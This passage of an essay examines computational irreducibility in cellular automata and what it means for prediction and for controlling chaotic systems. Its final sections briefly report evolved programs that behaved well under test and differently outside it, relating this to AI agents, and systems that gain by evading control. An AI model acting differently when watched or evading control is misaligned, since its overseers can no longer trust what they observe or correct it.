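Algorithm C skips most generations. For example, it can get from generation 15 to generation 30 in one step by squaring 2^15. Algorithm B has to go through every generation, but it is still far faster than A. Rucker once interpreted irreducibility as the lack of a formula that gives the answer directly. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that B would be faster than A even if no such formula existed, so the lack of a formula does not make a process irreducible.

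Rules 90 and 30 make a sharper contrast. Their first few rows from a single black cell are as follows, with # for black:

```
             Rule 90                Rule 30
step 0          #                      #
step 1        # . #                  # # #
step 2      # . . . #              # # . . #
step 3    # . # . # . #          # # . # # # #
step 4  # . . . . . . . #      # # . . # . . . #
```

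After a few hundred steps, Rule 90 has drawn an intricate arrangement of triangles within triangles. But a cell turns black under this rule exactly when one of its two neighbours was black and the other was white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, each new cell is the sum of its two upper neighbours, keeping only the remainder after division by 2. Pascal's triangle grows by the same addition. Every second cell in row n therefore corresponds to one of the binomial coefficients "n choose 0", "n choose 1" and so on up to "n choose n", and the cell is black if that coefficient is odd. ("n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n.)

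Nobody has to calculate a coefficient to find out whether it is odd. It is enough to write both numbers as sums of different powers of two. The coefficient is odd exactly when every power in the sum for k also appears in the sum for n. Since

```
 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8
```

The coefficient "1,000 choose 8" is odd, so the cell 984 places to the left of the centre is black at step 1,000. The coefficient "1,000 choose 4" is even, because 4 is not one of the distinct powers of two that add up to 1,000, so the cell 992 places to the left is white. A simulation would need about a million cell updates to establish either fact. The sum has six terms, so the row contains 2^6, or 64, black cells.

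Zenil and colleagues report that nobody knows a shortcut for finding an arbitrary cell in Rule 30. The column below the starting cell is so irregular that Wolfram's software, Mathematica, has used the rule to generate random numbers. Wolfram offers $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether finding its nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Proving that it does would not rule out a shortcut, because simulating n steps takes about n^2 cell updates.

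Rule 90 shows that an intricate pattern is weak evidence of irreducibility. Failed searches for a shortcut are better evidence, though not proof. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment with three-state Turing machines, the prediction software failed on only eight of 1,684 machines after a second attempt with more data. Those eight ran longest, one of them for 894 million steps. Shortcuts were therefore common among the machines tested, but machines with only three internal states may be unusually easy to predict.

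### What a proof would have to show

In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to state Wolfram's idea precisely enough for mathematicians to prove. Any single state has a trivial shortcut, a program that prints the stored answer, so the definition has to concern programs that give the right state after n steps for every n. Requiring these programs to pass through exactly the same states as the original automaton is too strict, because a program could run the automaton with black and white exchanged and switch the colours back at the end, avoiding the original states without skipping any work.

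Their solution has three parts:

1. A simulator is a program that produces the automaton's states in order, up to the nth.
2. An approximation of a simulator produces a series of results in the same order. A fixed program can turn each result into the corresponding state in much less time than the best simulator takes per step, on average.
3. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for every n, is an approximation of a simulator.

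Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can then be faster than the best simulator by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that computes the states passes through results that are easy to convert. Adding the conversions makes the program a simulator and barely increases its running time, so the original program cannot have been much faster than the best simulator.

Rule 90 fails this test, because a program can write out row n in a time proportional to n. Nobody has proved that any automaton passes. Zwirn and Delahaye suggested Rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with some functions such as the powers of two in decimal notation. By their own theorem, the powers of two seem to fail. Listing every power up to 2^n means writing a number of digits that grows like n^2, whereas repeated squaring with fast multiplication computes 2^n alone in far less time. In *Explaining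 Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) still described the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem.

Mathematicians know more about Rule 110 than about Rule 30. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can run any program given the right starting row. Because of the halting problem, no program can therefore answer every question about what Rule 110 will ever do. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting a cell of Rule 110 after a given number of steps is as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than a step-by-step run, they could speed up all those other problems in the same way. Most researchers think that some of the problems are "inherently sequential",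 so that extra processors cannot help this much, but as *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) acknowledges, nobody has proved it.

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that any computation as powerful as a Turing machine is irreducible, and describes this as straightforward to prove. The disagreement with Zwirn is largely about definitions. A universal system cannot have a large shortcut that works for every program, because some programs have no large shortcut. This is a weaker condition than Zwirn and Delahaye's, and it leaves open whether particular starting rows have shortcuts.

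### Emergence as the lack of a shortcut

Bedau's definition of weak emergence, as behaviour that people can derive only by simulation, depends on some processes having no shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a pendulum and a pinball machine. A simple formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, so nobody has to follow every swing. No such formula exists for the ball in a pinball machine. But people also lacked the pendulum's formula before they had trigonometry, so a sceptic can ask whether mathematicians just haven't discovered the pinball formula yet.

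According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Bedau answers this by appealing to irreducibility. If the ball's path is irreducible, no future mathematics will provide a shortcut, and the path is unpredictable because of the machine itself, not human ignorance. This kind of emergence would be permanent, but it would not require the new laws or forces that make strong emergence hard to accept.

The philosopher Philippe Huneman thinks an interesting case of emergence should also show stable regularities on a large scale. On his account, the behaviour of the individual parts is irreducible, but the behaviour of the whole is not. This would explain why biologists and economists can find useful laws without tracing every molecule or purchase.

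Both accounts assume that irreducible processes exist, which nobody has proved in the strict sense. They also assume that irreducibility makes a process unpredictable, which Tabatabaei Ghomi disputes.

### The objection that prediction is graded

Tabatabaei Ghomi goes through the main things that irreducibility could mean and asks what each would prevent.

- It may mean that the process is subject to the halting problem. This rules out one method that works in all cases, but scientists could still have many methods that each work for a broad range of cases.
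- It may mean that no algorithm's workload grows more slowly. This guarantees an advantage only when n is large enough. In one of his examples, a wasteful version of algorithm B takes more operations than algorithm A until the tenth generation.
- It may mean that exact prediction belongs to a family of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. The best-known is to find the shortest tour of a set of towns. Trying every tour of 100 towns would take longer than the age of the universe, but programs quickly find tours that are nearly as short as possible.

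He concludes that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, for every case, over unlimited time or with unlimited precision. Useful predictions are never perfect, and people judge them by how close they come. Weather forecasters, for example, use the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. In the version he describes, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters each predict rain on six of them. The one who gives every forecast with 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who gives every forecast with 90% confidence scores 0.66. The first forecaster's predictions are clearly more useful, though both forecasters are far from perfect.

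This creates a dilemma for Bedau. If a system counts as emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without running it, then every physical system is emergent, because measurement errors alone prevent perfect prediction, and the term no longer separates some systems from others. But if good approximate predictions are enough to make a system predictable, an emergent system may be predictable even though it is irreducible.

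Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and the philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure it by how much simulation a prediction requires. Hovda found that the amount depends on the formal language and on what one counts as a step. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that such a measure partly reflects the observer's choices, whereas irreducibility was appealing because it did not depend on an observer.

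The objection is weaker for programs than for physical systems, because perfect prediction is a reasonable standard when a program's starting state is known exactly. The standard also distinguishes between automata, since we can predict Rule 90 perfectly without simulating it, but nobody knows how to do this for Rule 30. Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that irreducibility does not rule out good approximate predictions, but this doesn't show that such predictions exist for any particular program.

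### Coarse-graining an automaton

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for approximate predictions by coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few grouped quantities instead of all its details. They divided a row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that would advance the coarse row by N of the original steps at a time. They accepted the new rule only if running the original automaton and then grouping the cells always gave the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule. The coarse prediction is therefore exact, but it leaves out most of the detail.

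Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns, but some of its behaviour can be predicted without running every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and represented each block by one coarse cell, which is black only if all three cells are black. The coarse row then follows Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it were black. This works because Rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five black cells in the row above. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, whatever surrounds it, so a stretch of 101 cells will have shrunk to three after 49 steps. However, the coarse row shows seven of the eight possible blocks as white, so it cannot distinguish an empty block from one with two black cells.

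Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. This number overstates how much people can predict, because the coarse rule may be as complicated as the original. Rule 30 is among the 16 failures, and they did not know whether these were due to limited computing power or a deeper reason. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) is among the later work on better search methods, so the count may change.

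Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for Rule 110 matters most to the philosophical argument, because they regarded Rule 110 as the only one of the 256 rules proved to be irreducible. When each block of five cells is replaced by a single cell, Rule 110 becomes Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. But the single cell is black only when the block is 01010, which Rule 110 never produces, so Rule 0 predicts only that this pattern will not appear after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this prediction trivial. They also found more detailed descriptions of Rule 110, but these simplify it much less. With blocks of eleven cells, they could eliminate only 463 of the 2,048 possible blocks.

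This limits how much the experiment supports the critics of irreducibility. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (Sornette, 2008) cites Rule 110 as a case in which coarse-graining produced a much simpler, predictable system. It did, but nobody running a program on Rule 110 would learn anything from the prediction. Rule 146 is a more useful example, though nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

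In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that the rules governing large-scale behaviour tend to be very simple. They conclude that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks of cells grow. This helps a physicist looking for any regularity, but it does not guarantee one that describes a particular feature of the system.

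### Hashlife: exact prediction with steps left out

A shortcut can preserve every detail. In the early 1980s Bill Gosper devised an algorithm called Hashlife for the Game of Life, where no influence can travel faster than one cell per step. The contents of an 8-by-8 square alone therefore determine what its central 4-by-4 cells will be two steps later. Hashlife calculates this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever an identical square appears anywhere on the grid.

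Hashlife builds the answers for large squares from those for smaller ones, and doubling a square's width doubles the number of steps its answer covers. For a square 1,024 cells wide, the answer is the state of its centre 256 steps later. In a regular pattern, such as a glider gun, the same squares recur, so Hashlife can reuse stored answers and jump billions of steps ahead. In a disordered pattern few squares recur, and storing and looking up answers can make Hashlife slower than plain simulation.

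Hashlife shows that whether a shortcut exists depends on the starting pattern as well as the rule. The Game of Life is universal, so no large shortcut can work for all patterns, but many patterns have one. Zwirn may be right that nobody could have guessed the glider gun's behaviour without a simulation, but the gun repeats its cycle every 30 steps, so anyone who has simulated one cycle and sees that nothing will get in the gliders' way can predict the rest. Similarly, nobody knows a way to skip the R-pentomino's disorderly steps, but once the pattern has settled, its state at step one million is easy to work out.

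### How the defenders can reply

Zwirn's account of emergence suggests an answer to Tabatabaei Ghomi, though Zwirn does not mention him there. Zwirn says emergence has an objective part, which is that no algorithm reaches the exact result without going through the intermediate results or something close to them. It also has a subjective part, which is that the result surprises us because human brains cannot follow so many steps. Beings that could calculate far better than we can might find the Game of Life unsurprising, but they would still have to go through the steps of an irreducible process. On this view, approximate predictions do not count against emergence, because the objective part concerns only the exact result.

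This saves the concept but makes it less useful to someone who wants to know whether a program will cause trouble, because a program could be irreducible in every detail and still be predictable in the one respect that matters to its users.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) draws a much larger conclusion, using irreducibility to explain how living things can act autonomously. It includes a theorem that no general algorithm can predict an irreducible system with much less work than simulation requires. But the proof follows directly from how the paper defines irreducibility, so it does not show that any organism or program is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye more cautiously suggest that if the process that led from inanimate matter to life is irreducible, people may never be able to understand life in the sense of anticipating the result from the starting conditions.

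### Who chooses the quantities?

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, argues that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects a failure to find the right variables. He gives the example of air in a room, whose molecules move in very complicated ways while its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. This is a fair point about gases, and climate forecasters also succeed by using averages. But some systems may not have such variables, or may have ones that don't tell people what they need to know.

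Israeli and Goldenfeld tried many ways of grouping the cells and kept those that led to a consistent rule, rather than starting with a question about Rule 146. They acknowledge that whether a detail is "redundant" depends on what the coarse description is meant to capture. A scientist who can study whatever turns out to be predictable has an easier task than someone who needs the answer to a particular question.

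Sornette replied to a similar worry in his 2008 essay, writing that people do not much care what time they will go to a particular shop and would rather foresee the major turning points in their health, love and work. He is right about what matters to people, but some of these turning points depend on small details. For example, two people may marry because they happened to be in the same shop at the same time.

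People can also need different quantities from the same system, as an insurer and a coastal town do with hurricanes. Long runs of Rule 30 suggest that black and white cells appear about equally often in its middle column, although nobody has proved that they always will. Knowing this frequency doesn't help someone who needs to predict the colour of the next cell.

Even a well-chosen quantity may be easier to measure than to predict. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues could tell from the compressibility of their soup when self-copying programs had taken over. But they had no rule for calculating future compressibility from its present value, so they had to run the soup to find out when, or whether, a takeover would happen.

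Some useful properties of universal automata cannot be predicted in every case. Suppose a coarse description of Rule 110 always recorded whether the program Rule 110 was running had stopped. A method for working out this description's whole future from any starting row would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Any description of Rule 110 that is predictable in all cases must therefore leave out whether its programs ever stop, which is often what the person running a program wants to know.

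## Controlling a system whose course cannot be foreseen

In a short essay for the online magazine Edge, Rucker writes that it is hopeless to try to keep a system within safe limits when we can't work out what it will do: "We can't predict and we can't control." Engineers usually answer that they can use feedback. They measure the system often and make small corrections, so they don't need a long-range forecast.

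### Rucker's claim and the engineers' answer

Rucker gives several reasons for his claim about prediction. He defines predicting an event as knowing a shortcut to its outcome, and he says a counting argument shows that there are too few shortcuts for most processes to have one. The only way to learn tomorrow's weather in detail is to wait for it, because any smaller model is inaccurate and its errors grow. People can't predict their own actions either, since a mental simulation of themselves would run more slowly than they do. He gives no separate argument that control is impossible. He recommends accepting its loss and "surfing the chaotic waves".

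A surfer can control her board even though she can't forecast the shape of the wave ten seconds from now, because she feels the board tip and shifts her weight before she falls. A thermostat likewise keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. The thermostat also makes the room more predictable, since anyone can say what its temperature will be next Tuesday without knowing how cold it will be outside.

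In *Emergence and Control*, the blogger meanderingmoose (2020) takes a position close to Rucker's, arguing that anyone can create a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but controlling the whirlpool requires a mathematical model of how the water produces it. Keeping only its diameter at three centimetres would be as hard as controlling everything about it, because all parts of its behaviour are connected.

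The diameter is a good candidate for feedback control. Someone who can watch the whirlpool and adjust a sluice gate upstream, and who knows which way the gate changes the diameter, can move the gate a little whenever the diameter drifts. They don't need a model of the rest of the flow. The blogger is right that such control is inexact, but keeping the whirlpool close to three centimetres across may be enough.

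### How small corrections can control chaos

Feedback control is harder when errors grow quickly. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled in 1988 that von Neumann had hoped to predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones with small, well-placed disturbances. Dyson thought this was a mistake, arguing that a small disturbance would only turn one chaotic motion into another. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for turning chaotic motion into regular motion with small disturbances.

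*The Control of Dynamical Systems* explains why chaos helps with control. A chaotic system typically has a practically unlimited number of periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat. These orbits are unstable, so the system never stays on one for long, but it keeps passing near them. Because small differences grow, a small push has a large effect. The controller chooses an orbit, waits until the system comes close to it, and then slightly changes an adjustable quantity at each step to keep the system there. By contrast, if a system already has a stable orbit, small changes can alter that orbit only slightly, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out.

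The logistic map, which replaces x with rx(1−x), shows how this works. At r = 3.9 it is chaotic, but it has a fixed point at 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436. A system that starts at exactly this value stays there. A small error e changes the next value by r(1−2x)e, which is −1.9e at the fixed point, so errors nearly double at each step and change sign. Changing r by a small amount d changes the next value by x(1−x)d, or about 0.19d. Together these give

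```
 next error  ≈  −1.9 e + 0.19 d
```

The controller makes the right-hand side zero by setting d to about ten times e. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* gives the general form of this rule, in which the correction is proportional to the distance from the fixed point.

If x is 0.01 too high, the controller raises r by about 0.1 for one step. The error shrinks to about 0.001, whereas without control it would have grown to about 0.019. The following table continues both cases:

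| Step | Error without control | Error with control | r for the next step, with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 3.9997 |
| 1 | −0.0194 | −0.0009 | 3.8912 |
| 2 | 0.0354 | −0.000007 | 3.8999 |
| 3 | −0.0721 | less than a billionth | 3.9000 |
| 4 | 0.1167 | less than a billionth | 3.9000 |
| 5 | −0.2749 | less than a billionth | 3.9000 |

Real instruments are less accurate than this. If each measurement of x may be wrong by up to 0.003, the controller's corrections will be slightly wrong too. The formula implies that they leave an error of only about 0.006, which the controller can correct at the next step, and it can keep doing this indefinitely. The same instrument is not accurate enough for long forecasts, because errors near the fixed point grow by a factor of 1.9 at each step. A forecast would be wrong by more than 0.1 after about six steps.

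The controller also has to wait until x comes close to the fixed point. If it may change r by at most 0.1, x must be within about 0.01 of that point. If x visited every part of its range equally often, this would happen about once in 44 steps. With a limit of 0.01 on changes in r, the wait would be about ten times as long.

Controlling one small part of a system can sometimes regulate the rest. In simulations, *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) uses the logistic map, with its parameter set to 3.9, to drive a chain of oscillators into chaos. Applying the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke control method to the map alone brings out regular motions in the oscillators.

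Later versions of the method need less knowledge of the system. *Fuzzy Control of Chaos* describes one, occasional proportional feedback, that requires no model, only a quantity that the controller can adjust. According to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, noise can cause occasional bursts under the original method, in which the system wanders far from the chosen orbit. The controller then has to wait for the system to return, which may be acceptable for a laser but not for an aircraft.

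### Tests in the laboratory and in space

In 1990 William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano tried the method on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip that becomes stiffer or softer as the magnetic field around it changes. They clamped the ribbon upright so that it bent under its own weight, and an alternating field made it sway chaotically. When they made small changes to the steady part of the field, the ribbon settled into regular swaying. They had no equations for the ribbon, so they worked out these changes from records of its position. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* lists successes with other systems, including an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

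In 1992, Alan Garfinkel and colleagues applied a similar method to a piece of rabbit heart that they had made beat irregularly with drugs. They could not adjust any property of the system quickly enough, so they gave the tissue small electric shocks, timed to bring the next beat close to a regular rhythm. The beating became regular in eight of the eleven runs in which it had seemed chaotic. This was isolated tissue in a laboratory, so little can be concluded from it about treating patients. The control worked whatever the cause of the irregularity, but its success is weak evidence that the heart was chaotic, because David Christini and James Collins showed in 1995 that such methods can also regulate simulated systems whose irregularity comes from noise.

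The best-known example from space is ISEE-3, a probe that NASA launched in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982 Robert Farquhar and his colleagues began to redirect it towards a comet, although it carried too little fuel to get there directly. They used small engine burns and five close passes of the Moon, the last only about 120 kilometres above the surface. A slight change in a probe's approach to the Moon greatly changes its later path, so small burns were enough to steer it. In September 1985 the probe flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini–Zinner.

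Writers on chaos control like this example because it shows that small adjustments can steer a sensitive system. The control still depended on prediction, since the planners calculated the route far in advance and then corrected small departures from it. They could do this because they knew the law of gravity and the positions of the Earth and Moon very precisely, and because errors grew slowly enough for them to track the probe and respond. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) proposes using small corrections to keep a spacecraft near a point that follows the Moon around its orbit, which is closer to the original method.

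### What a controller needs

All of these controllers could measure, directly or indirectly, how far they were from the target. They also had a model that was accurate over short periods, even if it was only a rule about which way to push, and they could act before the errors became too large to correct.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than its Lyapunov time, roughly how long errors take to grow by a factor of 2.7. The corrections must also be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, a controller would need to make corrections on the scale of atoms, inside the brain, more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a brain.

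This conclusion depends on the word "completely". AI Impacts adds that if the brain is not chaotic at some intermediate scale, the random motion averages out there, and the important disturbances come from outside, where someone may be able to influence them. The essay also says that some human behaviour is easy to predict. A person who wants to control only that behaviour doesn't need to work at the level of atoms.

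A late measurement can be as bad as an inaccurate one. Suppose the controller of the logistic map always receives the value of x one step late, and chooses its correction by multiplying the old error by a constant. At r = 3.9, even the best constant shrinks the error by only about 5% a step in the long run, whereas an up-to-date measurement lets the controller remove nearly all of it at once. At r = 4, errors double at each step and no constant works. A better controller could use its model to make a short forecast, estimating the present value from the old one. Rucker's complaint that legislators are always "dousing last year's fires" fits a controller with a long delay better than control in general.

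A controller also needs enough different responses. The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. For example, a dial might be numbered from 0 to 5, with 0 following 5. A disturbance sets the dial to any of the six numbers. The controller detects the number and may then turn the dial forward by 0, 2 or 4 places, with the goal of bringing it to 0.

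| Disturbance sets the dial to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's best response | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Final reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The controller succeeds half the time, and no strategy can do better. Each response brings only one of the six numbers to 0, so three responses can deal with at most three disturbances. With all six responses, the controller would always succeed. More generally, if each response gives a different result for each disturbance, R responses can reduce D disturbances to no fewer than D/R results.

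Predicting a year in advance that the dial would show 3 would not help a controller that had no response to it. The condition about different results matters, though, because many systems absorb disturbances by themselves. A thick wall keeps out most changes in the weather, so the heating in a well-insulated house needs fewer settings.

### Which parts to act on

In a system with thousands of parts, a controller also has to choose where to act. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási claimed they could work this out from a network's wiring. They assumed that each part's next value is a weighted sum of the values of the parts that feed into it, and calculated how many parts someone would have to drive directly to bring the whole network to any chosen state.

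In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, a controller can control all three by acting only on A. But if A affects B, C and D directly, a controller that acts only on A always pushes the other three in the same proportions, so it can't set them separately. It has to act directly on two of them as well. Liu and his colleagues found that the parts a controller needed to act on were usually not the best-connected ones. Gene-regulation networks were especially difficult to control because the controller had to act directly on about 80% of their parts, while in some social networks acting on a few people would be enough.

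Biologists can turn skin cells into stem cells by activating four genes, so the figure for genes seems too high. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert made this objection in the same year. The figure is high because Liu and his colleagues required the ability to reach *every* state, but a biologist wants to reach only a few. Keeping a system within a wanted set of states can be much easier.

The weighted sums are also a strong assumption. If B, C and D in the example each depend on their own past values too, and that dependence fades at different rates, a controller can set all three by varying its input to A over time. Noah Cowan and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that including this dependence greatly changes the results.

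In 2016 Alexander Gates and Luis Rocha tested the claim on networks whose parts are either on or off. They compared many networks that had the same wiring but different rules, and they also looked at models of real gene regulation. Wiring alone sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many parts a controller needed, and it could also pick out the wrong ones. A network of three parts is enough to show why. Suppose that A and B both affect C:

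- If C is on only when A and B are both on, a controller can keep C off by keeping A off, whatever B does.
- If C is on when exactly one of A and B is on, keeping A off settles nothing, because C then follows B.

The wiring is the same in both cases, so a map of what influences what may help a controller decide where to look. The controller still has to know what effect each influence has.

### Flint's question

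Feedback usually comes from someone outside the system. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asks whether it could come from a small part of the system itself. Flint imagines a Life grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells. A designer chooses the state of every cell in one corner, a square of 10^20 by 10^20. All the other cells start at random, and the designer can't see them beforehand. The question is whether the designer can arrange the corner so that after 10^60 steps the whole grid looks roughly like a giant smiley face.

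The designer controls only one cell in 10^20 and acts only once, so any measuring and correcting has to happen within the grid. There is plenty of time for this, since a glider could cross the grid from corner to corner more than 10^29 times in 10^60 steps. But Life patterns are fragile. One stray live cell can ruin a working computer, and the designer's corner borders a vast area of random cells.

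Flint refined the question to ask for success in at least 99% of cases, because no arrangement can succeed against every possible random area. Richard Kennaway proved this in a comment on the post. The rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of the designer's pattern in the opposite corner, rotated 180 degrees. The whole grid would then look the same upside down, and Conway's rule would keep it that way forever, so it could never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down.

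Rival designs are very unlikely in practice. Oscar Cunningham estimated which patterns a large random area will contain. A given arrangement of n cells has a 1 in 2^n chance of appearing at any one place, so a grid with 10^60 places should contain any given arrangement of up to about 199 cells. That is roughly a 14-by-14 square, large enough for an eater but almost certainly too small for anything clever.

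#### Clearing the debris

Hobbyists agree that the random area would soon settle into what they call ash, a scattering of small patterns that are stable or oscillate. In the Usenet discussion *Ash*, Shintyakov (2008) reports that about 2.8% of cells are alive in a large enough field of ash, almost regardless of how many were alive at the start. But a machine building in the ash has to deal with individual objects, and this average can't be used to locate them.

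Building in empty space is far easier. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how hobbyists can encode a construction plan in the distances between a handful of gliders. So if a machine could reliably clear the ash, drawing the face would be mostly an engineering problem.

Nobody has built such a machine, though people have worked on the problem for more than thirty years. In *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)*, Callahan (1994) showed how to destroy one block, the most common stable object, without knowing exactly where it is. He added that clearing space in general was probably harder than he had thought.

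The forum discussion *Life inside the game of life* contains the most detailed early experiments. A participant called itaibn fired gliders into random ash, one at a time. With 200 or 1,000 steps between gliders, they gradually cut a narrow path, sometimes 10,000 cells long. At the shorter interval, each cell of path took about 20 gliders. Firing more quickly didn't seem to work. Some runs stopped when a collision happened to create an eater, which then absorbed every later glider. A method for making a wider path looked promising at first but failed in further tests.

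Cunningham had similar trouble when he slowly fired gliders along twenty neighbouring lanes. He had hoped each collision would remove more ash than it created. Instead, the ash grew towards the source of the gliders, like a stalagmite.

A machine with sensors might do better, but in Life the only way to examine an object is to send something to hit it. Dave Greene, an experienced Life designer, sketched a cautious design for such a machine in the Usenet discussion in 2009. His cleaner would shelter behind a wall of blocks and test one cell at a time with a reaction that destroyed most common objects. An "all clear" signal would return if the cell was empty. Otherwise the cleaner would start again from the first cell, because the test had probably made new ash. Greene recognised that an eater might absorb the tests indefinitely, so the cleaner would also have to detect this and try something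 else. He admitted that the crucial reaction was "a matter of wild speculation".

A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a cleaner doesn't have to be foolproof, because the copies will on average increase if each one clears space for another more than half the time. The participant also noted that someone could design debris that sends back a false "all clear", which would make the cleaner start building in a space that wasn't empty.

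Greene was more hopeful by late 2021. Commenting on Flint's post, he reported significant progress in the previous year and thought a surprisingly reliable cleaner might exist, although the technology wasn't "entirely proven yet". The search was continuing in the summer of 2026, when a contributor to the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* mentioned looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. Flint's question remains open, because no one has shown that a cleaner works often enough or proved that it can't.

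#### Would the pattern have to be intelligent?

Flint conjectures that any pattern that controls a region much larger than itself must perceive, think and act in a way that people would recognise as artificial intelligence. Several commenters doubt this. Richard Ngo mentions trees and bacteria, which began small and reshaped the Earth without thinking. Itaibn, who did the glider experiments, argues that ash is much the same everywhere, so one good method of clearing it would work across the whole grid. Inventing the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could supply that, and the pattern would only have to carry it out. Flint replies that he doesn't think unintelligent machines could do something similar in our own universe, but if they could, he would rather study them than artificial intelligence.

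Another comment is that nothing in Life outruns a glider across empty space, so a pattern can't be warned of one in time to build a defence. Flint answers that animals can't dodge individual particles of light either, and they manage because they are so much larger than the particles. This is a fair reply if Life machines can be large and tough enough to survive collisions, which is part of what remains unproved.

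Life may also be a misleading guide to the physical world. Paul Christiano notes that our physics seems reversible, which means that two different states never lead to the same later state. A controller therefore can't turn many different messes into one tidy result unless it moves the differences somewhere else, as a refrigerator releases heat into the kitchen. In Life, many different patterns can die out and leave the same empty space. Clearing ash might therefore be possible in Life even if nothing similar could tidy an arbitrary region of our universe.

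*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* turns some of Flint's ideas into definitions. A pattern is robust for a goal if it reaches that goal in all of a stated set of surroundings. For example, an eater ends up alone on the board after gliders fly into it from the right direction. A pattern is retargetable if a small change gives it a different goal, such as rotating a glider gun to fire into another corner. These qualities may conflict, because if a small change can redirect a machine, a chance collision may make that change too. A person who wants to be able to correct a machine therefore has to make sure that nothing else can easily redirect it.

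### Where feedback fails

Feedback corrects errors after they appear, so it cannot help with an error that is irreversible. In the logistic map, for example, if r is raised to 4.1 when x is 0.5, the next values are 1.025, −0.105, −0.48 and −2.9. Once x is greater than 1, the next value is negative for every positive r, and all later values stay negative. The controller therefore cannot bring x back by adjusting r within the positive range, however often it measures x.

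Avoiding this requires some foresight, though much less than a forecast of x. The product x(1−x) is never greater than ¼ when x is between 0 and 1, so if r never goes above 4, x never goes above 1, whatever path it takes. A controller may therefore be able to prevent irreversible harm by relying on a limit that rules it out. Somebody has to know where that limit is, though, and the researchers whose evolving program deleted their answer files didn't know that they needed one.

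Feedback also fails if the controller can't measure the quantity it is meant to control. A thermostat beside a hot lamp keeps the lamp's corner comfortable while the rest of the room gets cold, and its readings show no error. A faster or more precise thermostat would not help. Schoenauer's geological search had the same weakness, since it steered towards high scores and only an expert could see that the rocks were absurd. Some quantities are also hard to measure in time. For example, a doctor may learn only after years whether a treatment has prevented a disease.

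Feedback may also fail if the system responds to the controller. Programs in Ofria's experiment evolved to behave well in the test environment and differently outside it, and AI agents raise similar concerns. Ashby's dial shows how much the order of moves can matter. With six responses, the controller always wins if it acts after the disturbance. But if an opponent sees the controller's response before choosing the disturbance, the opponent can produce any reading, much as the box with two lights could falsify any forecast it received.

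Reactions to control can be manageable or even helpful. Drivers who avoid a busy road after hearing a traffic report, for example, often make traffic easier to manage. The danger is greatest when a system gains by evading control and can adapt faster than the controller. Robert Lucas described a related problem in economics in 1976. A pattern measured under one policy may disappear when a government bases a new policy on it, because people change their behaviour to suit the new policy.

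### Choosing a more predictable design

Someone who builds a system can often avoid these difficulties by choosing a different system. At r = 2 the logistic map has a fixed point at 0.5, and an error of e from that point becomes −2e² at the next step. An error of 0.1 shrinks in size to 0.02, then to 0.0008, then to about a millionth. The map needs no controller, and it predictably ends up at 0.5 from any starting value between 0 and 1.

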